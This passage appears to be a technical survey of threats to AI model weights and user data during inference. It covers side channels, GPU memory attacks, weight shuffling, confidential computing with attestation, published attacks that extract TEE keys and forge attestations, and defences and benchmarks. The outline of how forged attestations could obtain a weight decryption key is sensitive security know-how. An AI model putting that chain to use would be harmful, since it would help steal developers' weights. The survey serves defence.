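Suppose a medical assistant writes "The biopsy was negative" and sends each word in a separate packet. An eavesdropper who subtracts the fixed overhead from each packet sees lengths of 3, 6, 3 and 8. Few sensible sentences fit a long sequence of lengths. Song and colleagues mention earlier work that recovered tokens from encrypted traffic. But "positive" also has eight letters, so the eavesdropper might infer the subject of the message from the lengths but not the result.

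Running a model on one's own computer removes the network but not every side channel. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad, 2026) studied models that cut an image into pieces according to its shape, so that a tall image might produce three pieces and a square one five. On a desktop computer with an Intel processor, square images took about 2.3 times as long as tall ones, and another program on the machine could tell the two shapes apart every time. By also counting how often the processor fetched data from main memory, the program could distinguish dense images such as X-rays from sparse ones such as text documents. The images were synthetic, and the memory signal was weaker on an AMD processor with a larger cache.

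GPUs that don't clear their memory between programs are another risk. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, recovered another program's language-model responses from leftover data on Apple, Qualcomm and AMD GPUs.

These leaks matter to the data owner even when the model owner loses nothing. An attacker also needs to extract far less information than when stealing the weights, since a single bit can reveal that the model refused a customer's request.

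### Isolation, error correction and padding

Reserving a whole server for one customer removes the neighbour that most of these attacks need. This costs more when the customer can't keep the server busy, and it doesn't protect against a probe or a hijacked program. Placing tenants on separate memory controllers costs less and helps against the timing attack of November 2026. In Song and colleagues' test, a busy neighbour delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds on the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds on a different one.

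**Error-correcting memory** stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair bit flips. It stops GPUBreach as Lin and colleagues demonstrated it. On the A6000, it uses 3 GB of the 48 GB of memory and slows some programs by up to 10%. Other researchers have defeated error correction on ordinary computer memory by flipping three or more bits at once, so error correction makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Lin and colleagues also suggest that NVIDIA's driver should keep page tables away from users' data, so that a program could no longer hammer the rows next to the page tables.

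Metal shielding would block the signal that Horvath and colleagues picked up at a distance, but it helps less against someone who can open the case and place a probe on the chip. Against that attacker, they suggest either masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so that energy use no longer depends on the weight alone, or shuffling the order of operations. They did not measure how much overhead either would add to a language model.

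Timing leaks disappear if every request takes the same time, but then every request takes as long as the slowest. In Hadad's example, a tall image would need 2.3 times its normal processing time. Song and colleagues tried a related defence in which the victim always used 256 MiB of main memory, whatever it was doing. An attacker who adapted to this defence could tell small and large workloads apart with only 47% balanced accuracy, down from 96%. To hide the length of an answer, the server would also have to keep writing to memory after the answer had ended.

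A provider that streams text can pad every packet to the same size, but the number of packets still shows roughly how long the answer is. Sending several tokens at a time hides more, though the text then arrives in bursts.

### Shuffling the weights in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to make copied memory useless. It loads the layers in random order, scatters their 2 MB pages across the GPU's memory, and fills the idle capacity of the PCIe bus with meaningless traffic. The model's answers do not change because the GPU's address translation still finds the right pages.

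Scattering the pages greatly increases the number of possible orders. Copied memory that falls into 10 continuous blocks can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, while only 64 MB spread over 32 separate pages can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. With CloakLM running, the researchers could not reconstruct even 64 MB in eight hours, which had been enough time to reconstruct 11 GB.

They also simulated the Hermes attack in software, without attaching a recorder to the bus. The accuracy of the copied network, which sorted images into two classes, fell from about 90% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

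The measured costs were small:

| Model | Share of memory in continuous blocks, normally | Share with CloakLM | Time to shuffle | Extra loading time from filling the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 91.41% | 2.38% | 1.58 s | 9.1 s |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 95.57% | 1.57% | 1.61 s | 16.1 s |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion, on two GPUs | not given | not given | 2.95 s | 35.5 s |

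Once the model was running, the researchers measured no slowdown when they reshuffled the pages at most about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Filling the bus increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. That delay would do little to stop a patient attacker, so most of the protection has to come from the shuffling.

Jain and colleagues aim for "cost imposition, not secrecy", meaning that reconstruction should take more effort than training an equivalent model. An eight-hour test can't show that it does, particularly as their attacker simply tried one order after another. CloakLM leaves the numbers inside each page readable and in their original order, so if the secret model is fine-tuned from an open one, an attacker could probably find each page's place by comparing it with the public weights.

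The page tables may be a more direct weakness. CloakLM depends on the attacker not knowing which physical page belongs where, and its designers accept that anyone who can read this mapping will defeat it. Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA GPUs store the mapping in GPU memory, so a complete copy of that memory should include it. Jain and colleagues did not test an attacker who looked for the page tables in the copy.

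## Specifications and benchmarks of trusted hardware

Unlike CloakLM, confidential computing tries to stop the host's operator from reading the weights at all. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a TEE, and the owner releases the decryption key only after checking which software is running there.

### How the owner releases the key

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works as follows:

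1. The model owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A key service holds the decryption key.
2. The host starts the TEE and loads a program that can decrypt and run a model.
3. The hardware computes hashes of the program, the operating system and the boot software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the original changes.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the hashes and the public key.
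5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those the owner has approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it to the program.
6. The program recovers the decryption key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The host relays all these messages but gains little by tampering with them. If it loads a program that secretly writes the weights to disk, the hashes change and the key service withholds the key. If it substitutes its own public key, the hardware's signature no longer matches the document. It can copy the key service's reply but can't decrypt it without the private key inside the TEE.

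The program is normally not secret, so the owner must not put secrets in it. The program should work with many models, so that the owner seldom has to approve a new version.

The key's security depends heavily on where the key service runs. The cloud company's own service is the easiest to use, but the company can access it, and so can anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account. An owner who runs the service on a separate machine avoids this, but has to build it securely and check attestation documents correctly. If the service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves the TEE, which the research organisation RAND expects at its two highest security levels. This is difficult with some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage for the key. Wherever the service runs, an owner can keep it offline except when a server needs to load the model.

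### Risks in the hardware and in the setup

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks, which come with the confidential computing components, from introduced risks, which come from the way someone builds and configures the service. The main ones for the weights are these:

| Kind | Weakness | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Flaw in the processor's isolation or in the software that divides the machine | The host reads protected memory or forges an attestation |
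| Systemic | Flaw in the accelerator's protection | The host switches on debugging or reads the accelerator's memory |
| Systemic | Malicious part or code from a supplier | The attacker has a way in before the service starts |
| Systemic | Broken encryption or a stolen signing key | A fake TEE passes the check and receives the key |
| Introduced | Bug in the program inside the TEE | An attacker runs code next to the decrypted weights |
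| Introduced | Key service accepts a TEE in debug mode | The operator watches the program decrypt the weights |
| Introduced | Loose rules on who may use the key or edit those rules | Someone decrypts the weights outside the TEE |
| Introduced | Compromised build computer | The approved program already contains malicious code |

Owners can do little about systemic risks except install fixes quickly and, for the most sensitive models, pay experts to look for undiscovered flaws. They have more control over introduced risks, but these are easy to overlook. For example, an owner might fix a bug by replacing version 1 of the program with version 2. If the key service still accepts version 1, an attacker can start the old program, pass attestation and exploit the bug.

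Theft of the encrypted file also matters, because the thief can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption, and the owner can't change the key on a stolen copy.

### Two ways to include an accelerator

A TEE on the processor doesn't automatically cover the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two solutions.

An accelerator with native support for a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates its own memory, disables debugging and signs its own attestation. It can obtain the decryption key directly, so the processor handles only encrypted weights. Alternatively, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. A flaw in either TEE could then expose the model.

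Bridging attaches an accelerator to the processor's TEE without using any such features on the accelerator. The processor or the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into virtual machines, lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. An operator can also treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE, but then the operating system and all its services become possible targets for attack. The whitepaper calls bridging "not airtight" because the weights cross the connection unencrypted. A bus recorder like the one in the Hermes attack could capture them.

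NVIDIA's current GPUs natively support confidential computing, using one trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU and another on the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and prevents the host from accessing it. When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared key. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver places encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. Each message uses a different counter value, so identical messages look different on the bus and the receiver rejects replayed ones.

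In this mode, each GPU belongs to only one virtual machine, so an attacker cannot rely on sharing the GPU with another tenant, as GPUBreach did. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing.

### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

Most of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs appear to protect weights in their memory with access control alone. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), citing *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), explains that hardware firewalls close off a protected region of memory, but the data inside it stays unencrypted. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, by contrast, encrypts traffic to its external video memory, but makes no such statement about Hopper GPUs or the B200.

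| GPU | Protection of its own memory | Connection between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Access control | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Access control | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Access control and encryption | No NVLink |

Asad and Grunseid (2026) contradict the second row in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They write that weights stay encrypted in the memory of a B200, but they took the security features as given rather than testing them. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, which is consistent with unencrypted memory, but fast encryption circuits could give the same result. The evidence favours access control, though a clear statement from NVIDIA about each chip would settle the question.

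The difference matters most for physical attacks. The RTX card's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where an attacker could try to probe the wires. High-bandwidth memory is harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the processor. Encryption would not help if an attacker made the GPU output the weights, because the GPU would decrypt them first.

A large model also needs a secure connection between GPUs. Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted and reserves all eight GPUs in a server for one virtual machine. Blackwell encrypts it, so several customers can use separate groups of GPUs in one server. But Yin and Wang point out that the host runs the software that sets up these groups, and customers can't use attestation to verify this software or its routing tables.

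NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Rubin GPUs and says that one Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack.

### Closed models on a customer's premises

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for customers, such as banks, that run a developer's closed model on their own servers. The developer delivers the model encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key after attestation. The customer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. The developer doesn't see the inputs or the answers.

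NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* limits what each party can do. The customer's administrators can start the virtual machine, maintain the hardware and switch it off, but they can't read its memory or obtain the model's key. Whoever runs the key service decides which software can receive the key, and by default the host's administrators should not run it. If the customer's staff did both jobs, they could approve a program that exports the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take a stricter view, arguing that the guarantee fails if anyone but the model owner controls the key service, unless something stronger than software rules protects the service.

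NVIDIA's document excludes several ways in which the weights or the customer's data could leak:

- **Faulty inference code.** The program has to read requests from untrusted users. If one of them exploits a bug in it, attestation still succeeds because this is the program the owner approved.
- **A malicious virtual machine image from the developer, or an application that logs its inputs.** Both threaten the customer's data. Limits on outgoing traffic help, but only if the customer controls them.
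- **A compromised administrator of the attestation or key service.** This person could release the key to the wrong software.
- **Side channels.** Response times and packet sizes can still leak information, as in the laboratory experiments.
- **Physical attack.** The customer has the machine and can take as long as necessary.

The last exclusion is the most serious for this use, since the architecture is meant for machines the customer holds. NVIDIA's documents differ on it. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks and say that recording devices on the PCIe bus or the processor's memory bus should not be able to leak data. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 used such a device on the memory bus. A developer that distrusts its customer should therefore also control access to the server room or withhold its most valuable models.

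### Protecting the weights or the user's data

A service that protects the weights can still expose the user's text to the cloud company if the company decrypts each request on arrival and then passes it to the TEE. To keep the request secret, the user's software has to check the TEE's attestation and encrypt the request with a key that only the TEE can use. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental system that protects both the weights and the request. The developer checks the TEE before releasing the model's key, and the user checks it before sending any data.

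Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are designed mainly to keep users' requests secret, even from Apple and Google. Each company runs its own models on its own servers, so it does not need to hide the weights from an outside operator. The companies' claims about users' privacy are therefore weak evidence that a developer could safely put its weights on someone else's machine.

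The same hardware can also protect weights from the model owner's employees. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to do this from the start of training. Otherwise, an unencrypted copy left over from training could be easier to steal than the one in the TEE.

### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its measurements on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. In other tests, losses ranged from almost nothing to more than a third.

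*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a performance loss of less than 7% for most typical requests and traced it to transfers between the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a single H100. Throughput was 15.0% and 17.5% below normal for the two models tested. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by confidential throughput instead of normal throughput. The published percentages show how much extra capacity an operator would need to serve the same load.

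| Test | Hardware and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 and H200, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Under 7% for most requests |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, several models | 1.1% to 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34% to 39% |
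| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% or 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Wang and colleagues also saw typical response times increase by 20% to 29% at a fixed rate of requests. When they instead kept a fixed number of requests running, the increase was about 9% to 16%, except at one point where only the confidential server was overloaded.

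Most of this spread follows from simple arithmetic. If generating the next token for every request in a batch normally takes time t, and confidential mode adds a fixed time c, the share of throughput lost is

c / (t + c)

In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, t was 4.51 milliseconds and c was 2.28 milliseconds, so the server lost 34% of its throughput. If c stayed the same, a larger model or batch that raised t to 20 milliseconds would reduce the loss to 10%, and a GPU twice as fast as the one tested would halve the original t and raise the loss to about 50%. Yin and Wang saw this effect with a model that lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, both Blackwell GPUs.

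Zhu and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance, but in Wang and colleagues' test the larger model lost more. Total parameter count may be the wrong measure of size. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, divides its parameters among experts and uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B. Yin and Wang also measured greater losses for two models with experts (25% to 28%) than for two without (13% to 14%). This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Wang and colleagues did not record which operations took the extra time.

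Software can reduce c. Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program, so the GPU has to wait. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss on one GPU by moving this copy to a separate worker and grouping many GPU commands into one. Yin and Wang turned off the overlapping schedule, which raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Throughput without confidential mode was 4,522, so changing this one setting recovered 57% of the loss.

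Both teams trace the slowdown to the connection between processor and GPU, but they disagree about its main cause. Asad and Grunseid blame the extra time needed to send each command to the GPU, about 12 microseconds. Yin and Wang rule this out for their own test and blame small data transfers, which took 44 times as long as usual. The teams used different models and software versions, so both may be right about their own systems.

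When a service uses several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it further. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of common exchanges by about 10%. The effect on the whole service depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. Splitting each layer across GPUs requires an exchange in every layer, and this traffic is heaviest while the model processes the prompt. With eight GPUs and 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 3% for 2,048-token answers. Operators can reduce the loss by using fewer GPUs or by placing whole experts on different GPUs.

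Loading a model is much slower with the standard software. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load gpt-oss-120b with it and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote for confidential mode. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

NVIDIA sells these GPUs, and Yin, Wang, Asad and Grunseid work for companies in the confidential computing business. Their low figures are still somewhat credible because the same researchers also published losses above 25%. But many of the B300 results come from a single run, and differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little. An operator should expect a small loss only after adapting the software and testing its own workload.

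### What attestation leaves to outside auditors

A valid attestation shows only that hardware with a trusted signing key reported certain hashes. The program behind those hashes may still have bugs, and the hardware may not isolate memory as its maker claims.

Someone has to read the program to find out what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want its source code open to all parties and its build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then check that the approved hash belongs to the code it has read. NVIDIA considers this unnecessary in most cases and says the parties can agree on signed files, approved hashes and network rules instead. It accepts that high-security deployments may need a source review or an outside audit. NVIDIA's approach suits the developer, which usually supplies the program, better than the customer, which would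 have to trust code it has never seen.

The chip's signed report does not let either owner inspect the chip itself. A customer can ask an independent laboratory to test the chip, or rely on a published review such as the security company NCC Group's 2023 assessment of Amazon's claims about its Nitro servers. Performance benchmarks cannot replace these checks. Asad and Grunseid state that they did not audit any security property, and Wang and colleagues turned off Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of startup software, for their tests.

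## Laboratory attacks on trusted hardware

An attestation can be trusted only while its signing key stays secret. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers showed how to obtain such keys from Intel and AMD processors, first with cheap devices attached to the memory and later with software alone. Other researchers copied small models without any key by observing how a TEE ran them.

### Reading encrypted memory traffic

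A server processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, describe the usual method as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

Here v is the data, a is its address in memory, and c is the ciphertext, the encrypted form that travels over the bus. T turns the address into a mask m, P encrypts with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The formula has no input that changes with every write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program writes "yes", "no" and "yes" to one address, an observer might see 7A, C3 and 7A. The observer can't decrypt these values but learns that the first and third writes contained the same data.

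In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness to steal attestation keys. Their device sits between a memory module and its slot and passes the traffic to a second-hand logic analyser, which records digital signals. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

The attacker also needs control of the operating system. The Intel servers need at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, and the device can monitor only one channel. The researchers therefore changed the kernel so that the data they wanted passed through that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache, and controlled when the protected program ran.

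Intel's two kinds of TEE are SGX, which protects a single program in an area called an enclave, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Attestation for both depends on one Intel enclave that holds a certification key. To sign something, this enclave chooses a secret random number and processes it a few bits at a time, looking up a prepared value in a table for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table would hold 16 values. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each value as the enclave wrote the table, then watched which ciphertexts it read back. This revealed the random number, which is enough to calculate the private key from a single signature.

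*TEE.fail* (2025) extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor with Intel's "UpToDate" status, which means its owner had no missing update to install. Someone with that key can sign a report stating that any software they like is running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), even on a machine without one. *TEE.fail* tested 5th-generation Xeon processors, and Intel's notice about the attack also lists the 4th generation and Xeon 6. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, *TEE.fail* extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. That exposes the program's secrets, but it is a smaller result than extracting the processor's attestation key.

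Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's check without breaking its GPUs, by presenting a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. This let two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, pass the check while running without any TEE protection.

Two attacks on older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, came shortly before TEE.fail. Like TEE.fail, WireTap recorded ciphertexts and matched them to known data. Its hardware cost less than $1,000 and it produced an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Battering RAM used a device that interferes with memory traffic. According to Intel, it makes two addresses refer to the same memory, which lets the attacker read and change data that SGX is supposed to protect.

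### From a forged report to the weights

The owner's key service releases the weights' decryption key to any machine whose attestation has a valid signature and approved hashes. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can copy the approved hashes, which are not secret, add a public key of their own and sign the result. The service would accept this attestation and send the decryption key encrypted with the attacker's public key, so the attacker could decrypt it on an ordinary computer.

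The attacker also needs the encrypted weights. Whoever operates the server usually has that file already, since the server has to load it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Extract an attestation key from a current Intel processor | Demonstrated in TEE.fail |
| Sign a false report for an unprotected machine | Demonstrated in TEE.fail and WireTap |
| Pass the GPU check with another computer's attestation | Demonstrated in TEE.fail |
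| Receive a secret from a service that trusts the false report | Demonstrated in WireTap, on a blockchain's test network |
| Receive the decryption key for a developer's weights | Inferred |
| Decrypt the weights and run them elsewhere | Inferred |

The blockchain in the fourth row, Secret Network, keeps a master secret that it gives only to computers with a valid SGX attestation. Its test network accepted the WireTap researchers' forged report and sent them the secret. A key service for model weights relies on the same kind of attestation to decide whether to release a key, so a forged report would probably work there too, unless the service also checked which processor had signed the report and where that processor was.

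Protecting Intel's signing enclave better would not be enough by itself. Chuang and colleagues also used their device to read a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave, then used that key to obtain the network's master key without forging an attestation. A program that holds a model's decryption key could be vulnerable in the same way if it handles the key in memory that the device can monitor.

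### Forging AMD attestations with software alone

AMD's SEV-SNP protects whole virtual machines, as TDX does. Its attestation key depends on the firmware version, so someone who breaks old firmware can't pretend to be running a newer version. Every chip contains a secret root seed, and firmware has a security version v from 0 to 255. Put simply, the chip's start-up code hashes the seed 255 − v times and gives the firmware only the result. Version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes, and version 11 gets the result of 244. Hashing version 11's value once more gives version 10's value, but reversing the hash to get from 10 to 11 is impractical. Anyone who has the root seed can calculate the key for every version.

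Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, without tampering with the hardware. They installed older firmware through the server's remote-management controller. They then used a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021, without technical details, to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD had blocked that code from reading the fuses that store the chip's secrets but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this write access to recover the seed.

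The researchers reported the first flaw to AMD in January 2026 and the missing write protection in April. AMD issued a security notice on the first flaw. Once an attacker has extracted a chip's seed, new firmware can't restore trust in that chip, because the attacker can also derive the new version's key from the seed.

This attack is harder for a manufacturer to dismiss than one that needs a device on the memory bus, because SEV-SNP is meant to stop a host operator with full control of the software. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a model owner can avoid it for now by refusing to release keys to processors of that generation.

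### Copying a model by watching the TEE run it

An operator can also leave the attestation intact and observe the protected program as it runs. This is easiest with decision trees, which reach an answer by testing an input against a series of conditions, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a threshold.

*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a decision tree running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The attacker sends inputs to the tree and observes which way the program branches at each question. On Intel processors, the attacker reads the traces that branches leave in the branch predictor, and on AMD processors, runs the virtual machine one instruction at a time and reads its performance counters. To find out which value a question tests, the attacker changes one value at a time until the branch changes. If the question compares income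 with a secret threshold between 0 and 100,000, each input halves the possible range, so ten inputs narrow it to about 100.

The researchers copied ten trees with 17 to 469 nodes, using 55 to 20,632 queries for each. The copies gave the same answers as the originals on all the comparison data. An older attack that used only the answers achieved this for one of the ten trees, and its copy of the largest tree agreed with the original only 3% of the time.

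These scores come from tests of the search procedure, and the attack on real SGX hardware was more limited. The processor's record of recent branches could cover only trees up to eleven nodes deep, and six of the ten trees were deeper. The result also depended on how the software was compiled. Optimised builds of OpenCV, a popular library, resisted the SGX attack, though one of them was vulnerable on AMD.

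Neural networks are harder to copy this way because they perform mostly the same steps whatever their weights are, but those steps still depend on the architecture. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) timed individual instructions inside SGX and recovered the architectures of randomly generated networks with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library. They needed no physical access, but they had to know the library's version and have a copy of the program to analyse.

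Some networks also leak weights through their activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that common machine-learning software reads different parts of memory depending on the function's input. Sander and colleagues describe the attack as mainly recovering first-layer weights in networks run with a library for small devices.

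HyperTheft produces a working substitute for the secret model rather than its exact weights. The attacker trains a network, called a hyper-network, to turn the pattern of repeated ciphertexts from a model's run into weights that do the same job. They train it on their own models, which do different tasks with the same type of input. The attacker then records the pattern from the secret model's run and feeds it to the hyper-network, without querying the secret model.

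On tasks with two categories, such as telling healthy chest X-rays from diseased ones, the substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate, compared with 90% to 98% for the originals. Guessing would give about 50%. With ten categories, a simple substitute for one image network was only 68% to 73% accurate, but a majority vote among 21 substitutes was 91% to 94% accurate.

The test on a vision transformer, the target most similar to a language model, covered only its attention layers and treated the rest as public. For the other networks, Yuan and colleagues simulated recording the ciphertexts because their intended tool did not work with AMD's current firmware. AMD's newer processors also hide ciphertexts from the host's software. Chuang and colleagues showed that a device on the memory bus gets around that protection, but nobody has reported combining such a device with HyperTheft.

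None of these attacks has copied anything close to a large language model. HyperTheft builds a separate substitute for each category, so applying it directly to gpt-oss-120b, which chooses among 201,088 tokens, would require 201,088 substitutes to choose a single token. The experiments also used programs running on a CPU, while most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs. A forged attestation is a much greater threat to such a model, because one short key decrypts the whole file, whatever its size.

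Developers can protect smaller models by rewriting the program so that it follows the same steps and reads the same addresses for every input, though this slows the program down. Sander and colleagues also recommend limiting the host's access to performance counters. AMD has designed a feature that could do this, but few systems have it yet.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel considers bus devices outside the scope of its memory encryption and notes that it published this limit in 2021. It doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it kept the same position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers such devices out of scope.

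Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replies that enclaves' main benefits are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of which code is running. He argues that full physical protection would need the tamper-resistant casing of a hardware security module, a device built to store keys.

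According to Chuang and colleagues, the dispute arises because manufacturers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. A customer usually can't tell whether the exclusion of physical attacks matters, because an ordinary attestation doesn't show who has access to the machine. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, says, "We don't know where the hardware is," in Wombatech's copy of a news report, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

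RAND is stricter and expects a TEE that guards the most dangerous models to resist physical attack. By Intel's and AMD's own accounts, their server processors do not meet that standard by themselves. This matters more to a developer whose closed model runs on a customer's premises than to one that runs its model in its own guarded data centre.

### Custody, stronger encryption and known locations

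**Restricting physical access to the servers** is the most direct protection, since an attacker must reach a server to attach a device to it. Wombatech describes the large cloud companies' physical security as extremely robust, but says it is unclear whether a government could compel them to attack their own TEEs. Physical security also doesn't prevent software attacks like Shen and Qin's.

**Encryption that varies with each write** would remove the weakness behind TEE.fail and WireTap. The processor could add a counter n to the formula, so that m = T(a, n) and the same data would be encrypted differently each time. Earlier versions of SGX on personal computers avoided deterministic encryption, but they protected at most 512 MB. Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to protect up to 1 TB without having the processor store and check a counter for every block of memory. According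 to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change this in existing processors.

A program can add the variation itself. A comment under Schneier's post quotes a suggestion from the researchers to store a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory the data needs, which is a small increase for a few keys but hundreds of extra gigabytes for a large model's weights.

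**Integrity checks** let the processor detect altered data, but they use extra memory. An 8-byte check value for every 64-byte block, for example, would add 12.5% to the memory that the protected data takes. Intel says its integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode doesn't stop a device that only reads data, as in TEE.fail. A simple check value also doesn't detect when an attacker puts back an old block together with its old check value.

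*SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules that prove their identity at startup and then agree on a secret key with the processor to authenticate the traffic between them. The design would require new modules and make writes slower than reads, and an observer could still see when and where data moves.

**Binding attestation to a known location** needs no new chips. The key service keeps a list of processors in buildings that the model owner trusts and refuses all others. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server can forge reports only for that server, which isn't on the list. Intel says operators can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. The service should also require proof that the GPU is attached to the listed processor, or an attacker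 could again use an attestation from another computer.

A list of approved processors gives no protection if someone tampers with a machine on it, so the owner of the weights still has to trust whoever guards the building. An owner that puts valuable weights on another company's servers should therefore inspect the site before approving its processors, and repeat the inspection while the weights remain there.

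## Field surveys and break attempts for models on customers' devices

When a model runs on a phone, a laptop or a server in a customer's office, the possible thief owns the machine and controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). A developer can inspect a cloud company's building before sending its weights there, but it can't inspect every customer's device.

TEEs on these devices also tend to have little memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives figures of 16 to 64 MB for Arm's TrustZone, which is common on phones, and about 128 MB for Intel's SGX on personal computers. One feed-forward matrix in a single layer of LLaMA-3 8B takes 112 MB, and the model has 32 layers. Even with enough memory, multiplying by that matrix on the processor took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two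 seconds per token. Recent NVIDIA server GPUs can run a whole model under confidential computing, but most customers' devices don't have one.

### Models in mobile apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analysed 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that used machine learning, 41% left their models unprotected, so anyone could copy them from the installation package. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect or encrypt them, by examining the apps as they ran. Encrypting the file doesn't prevent this, because the phone's owner can read the decrypted model from memory.

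These figures are five years old and mostly concern small models for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. They show that ordinary file encryption is weak, but not how well a TEE-based design would work. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reviewed published attacks and defences for on-device models in a paper whose subtitle refers to "the gap between research and practice".

### Keeping some layers inside the TEE

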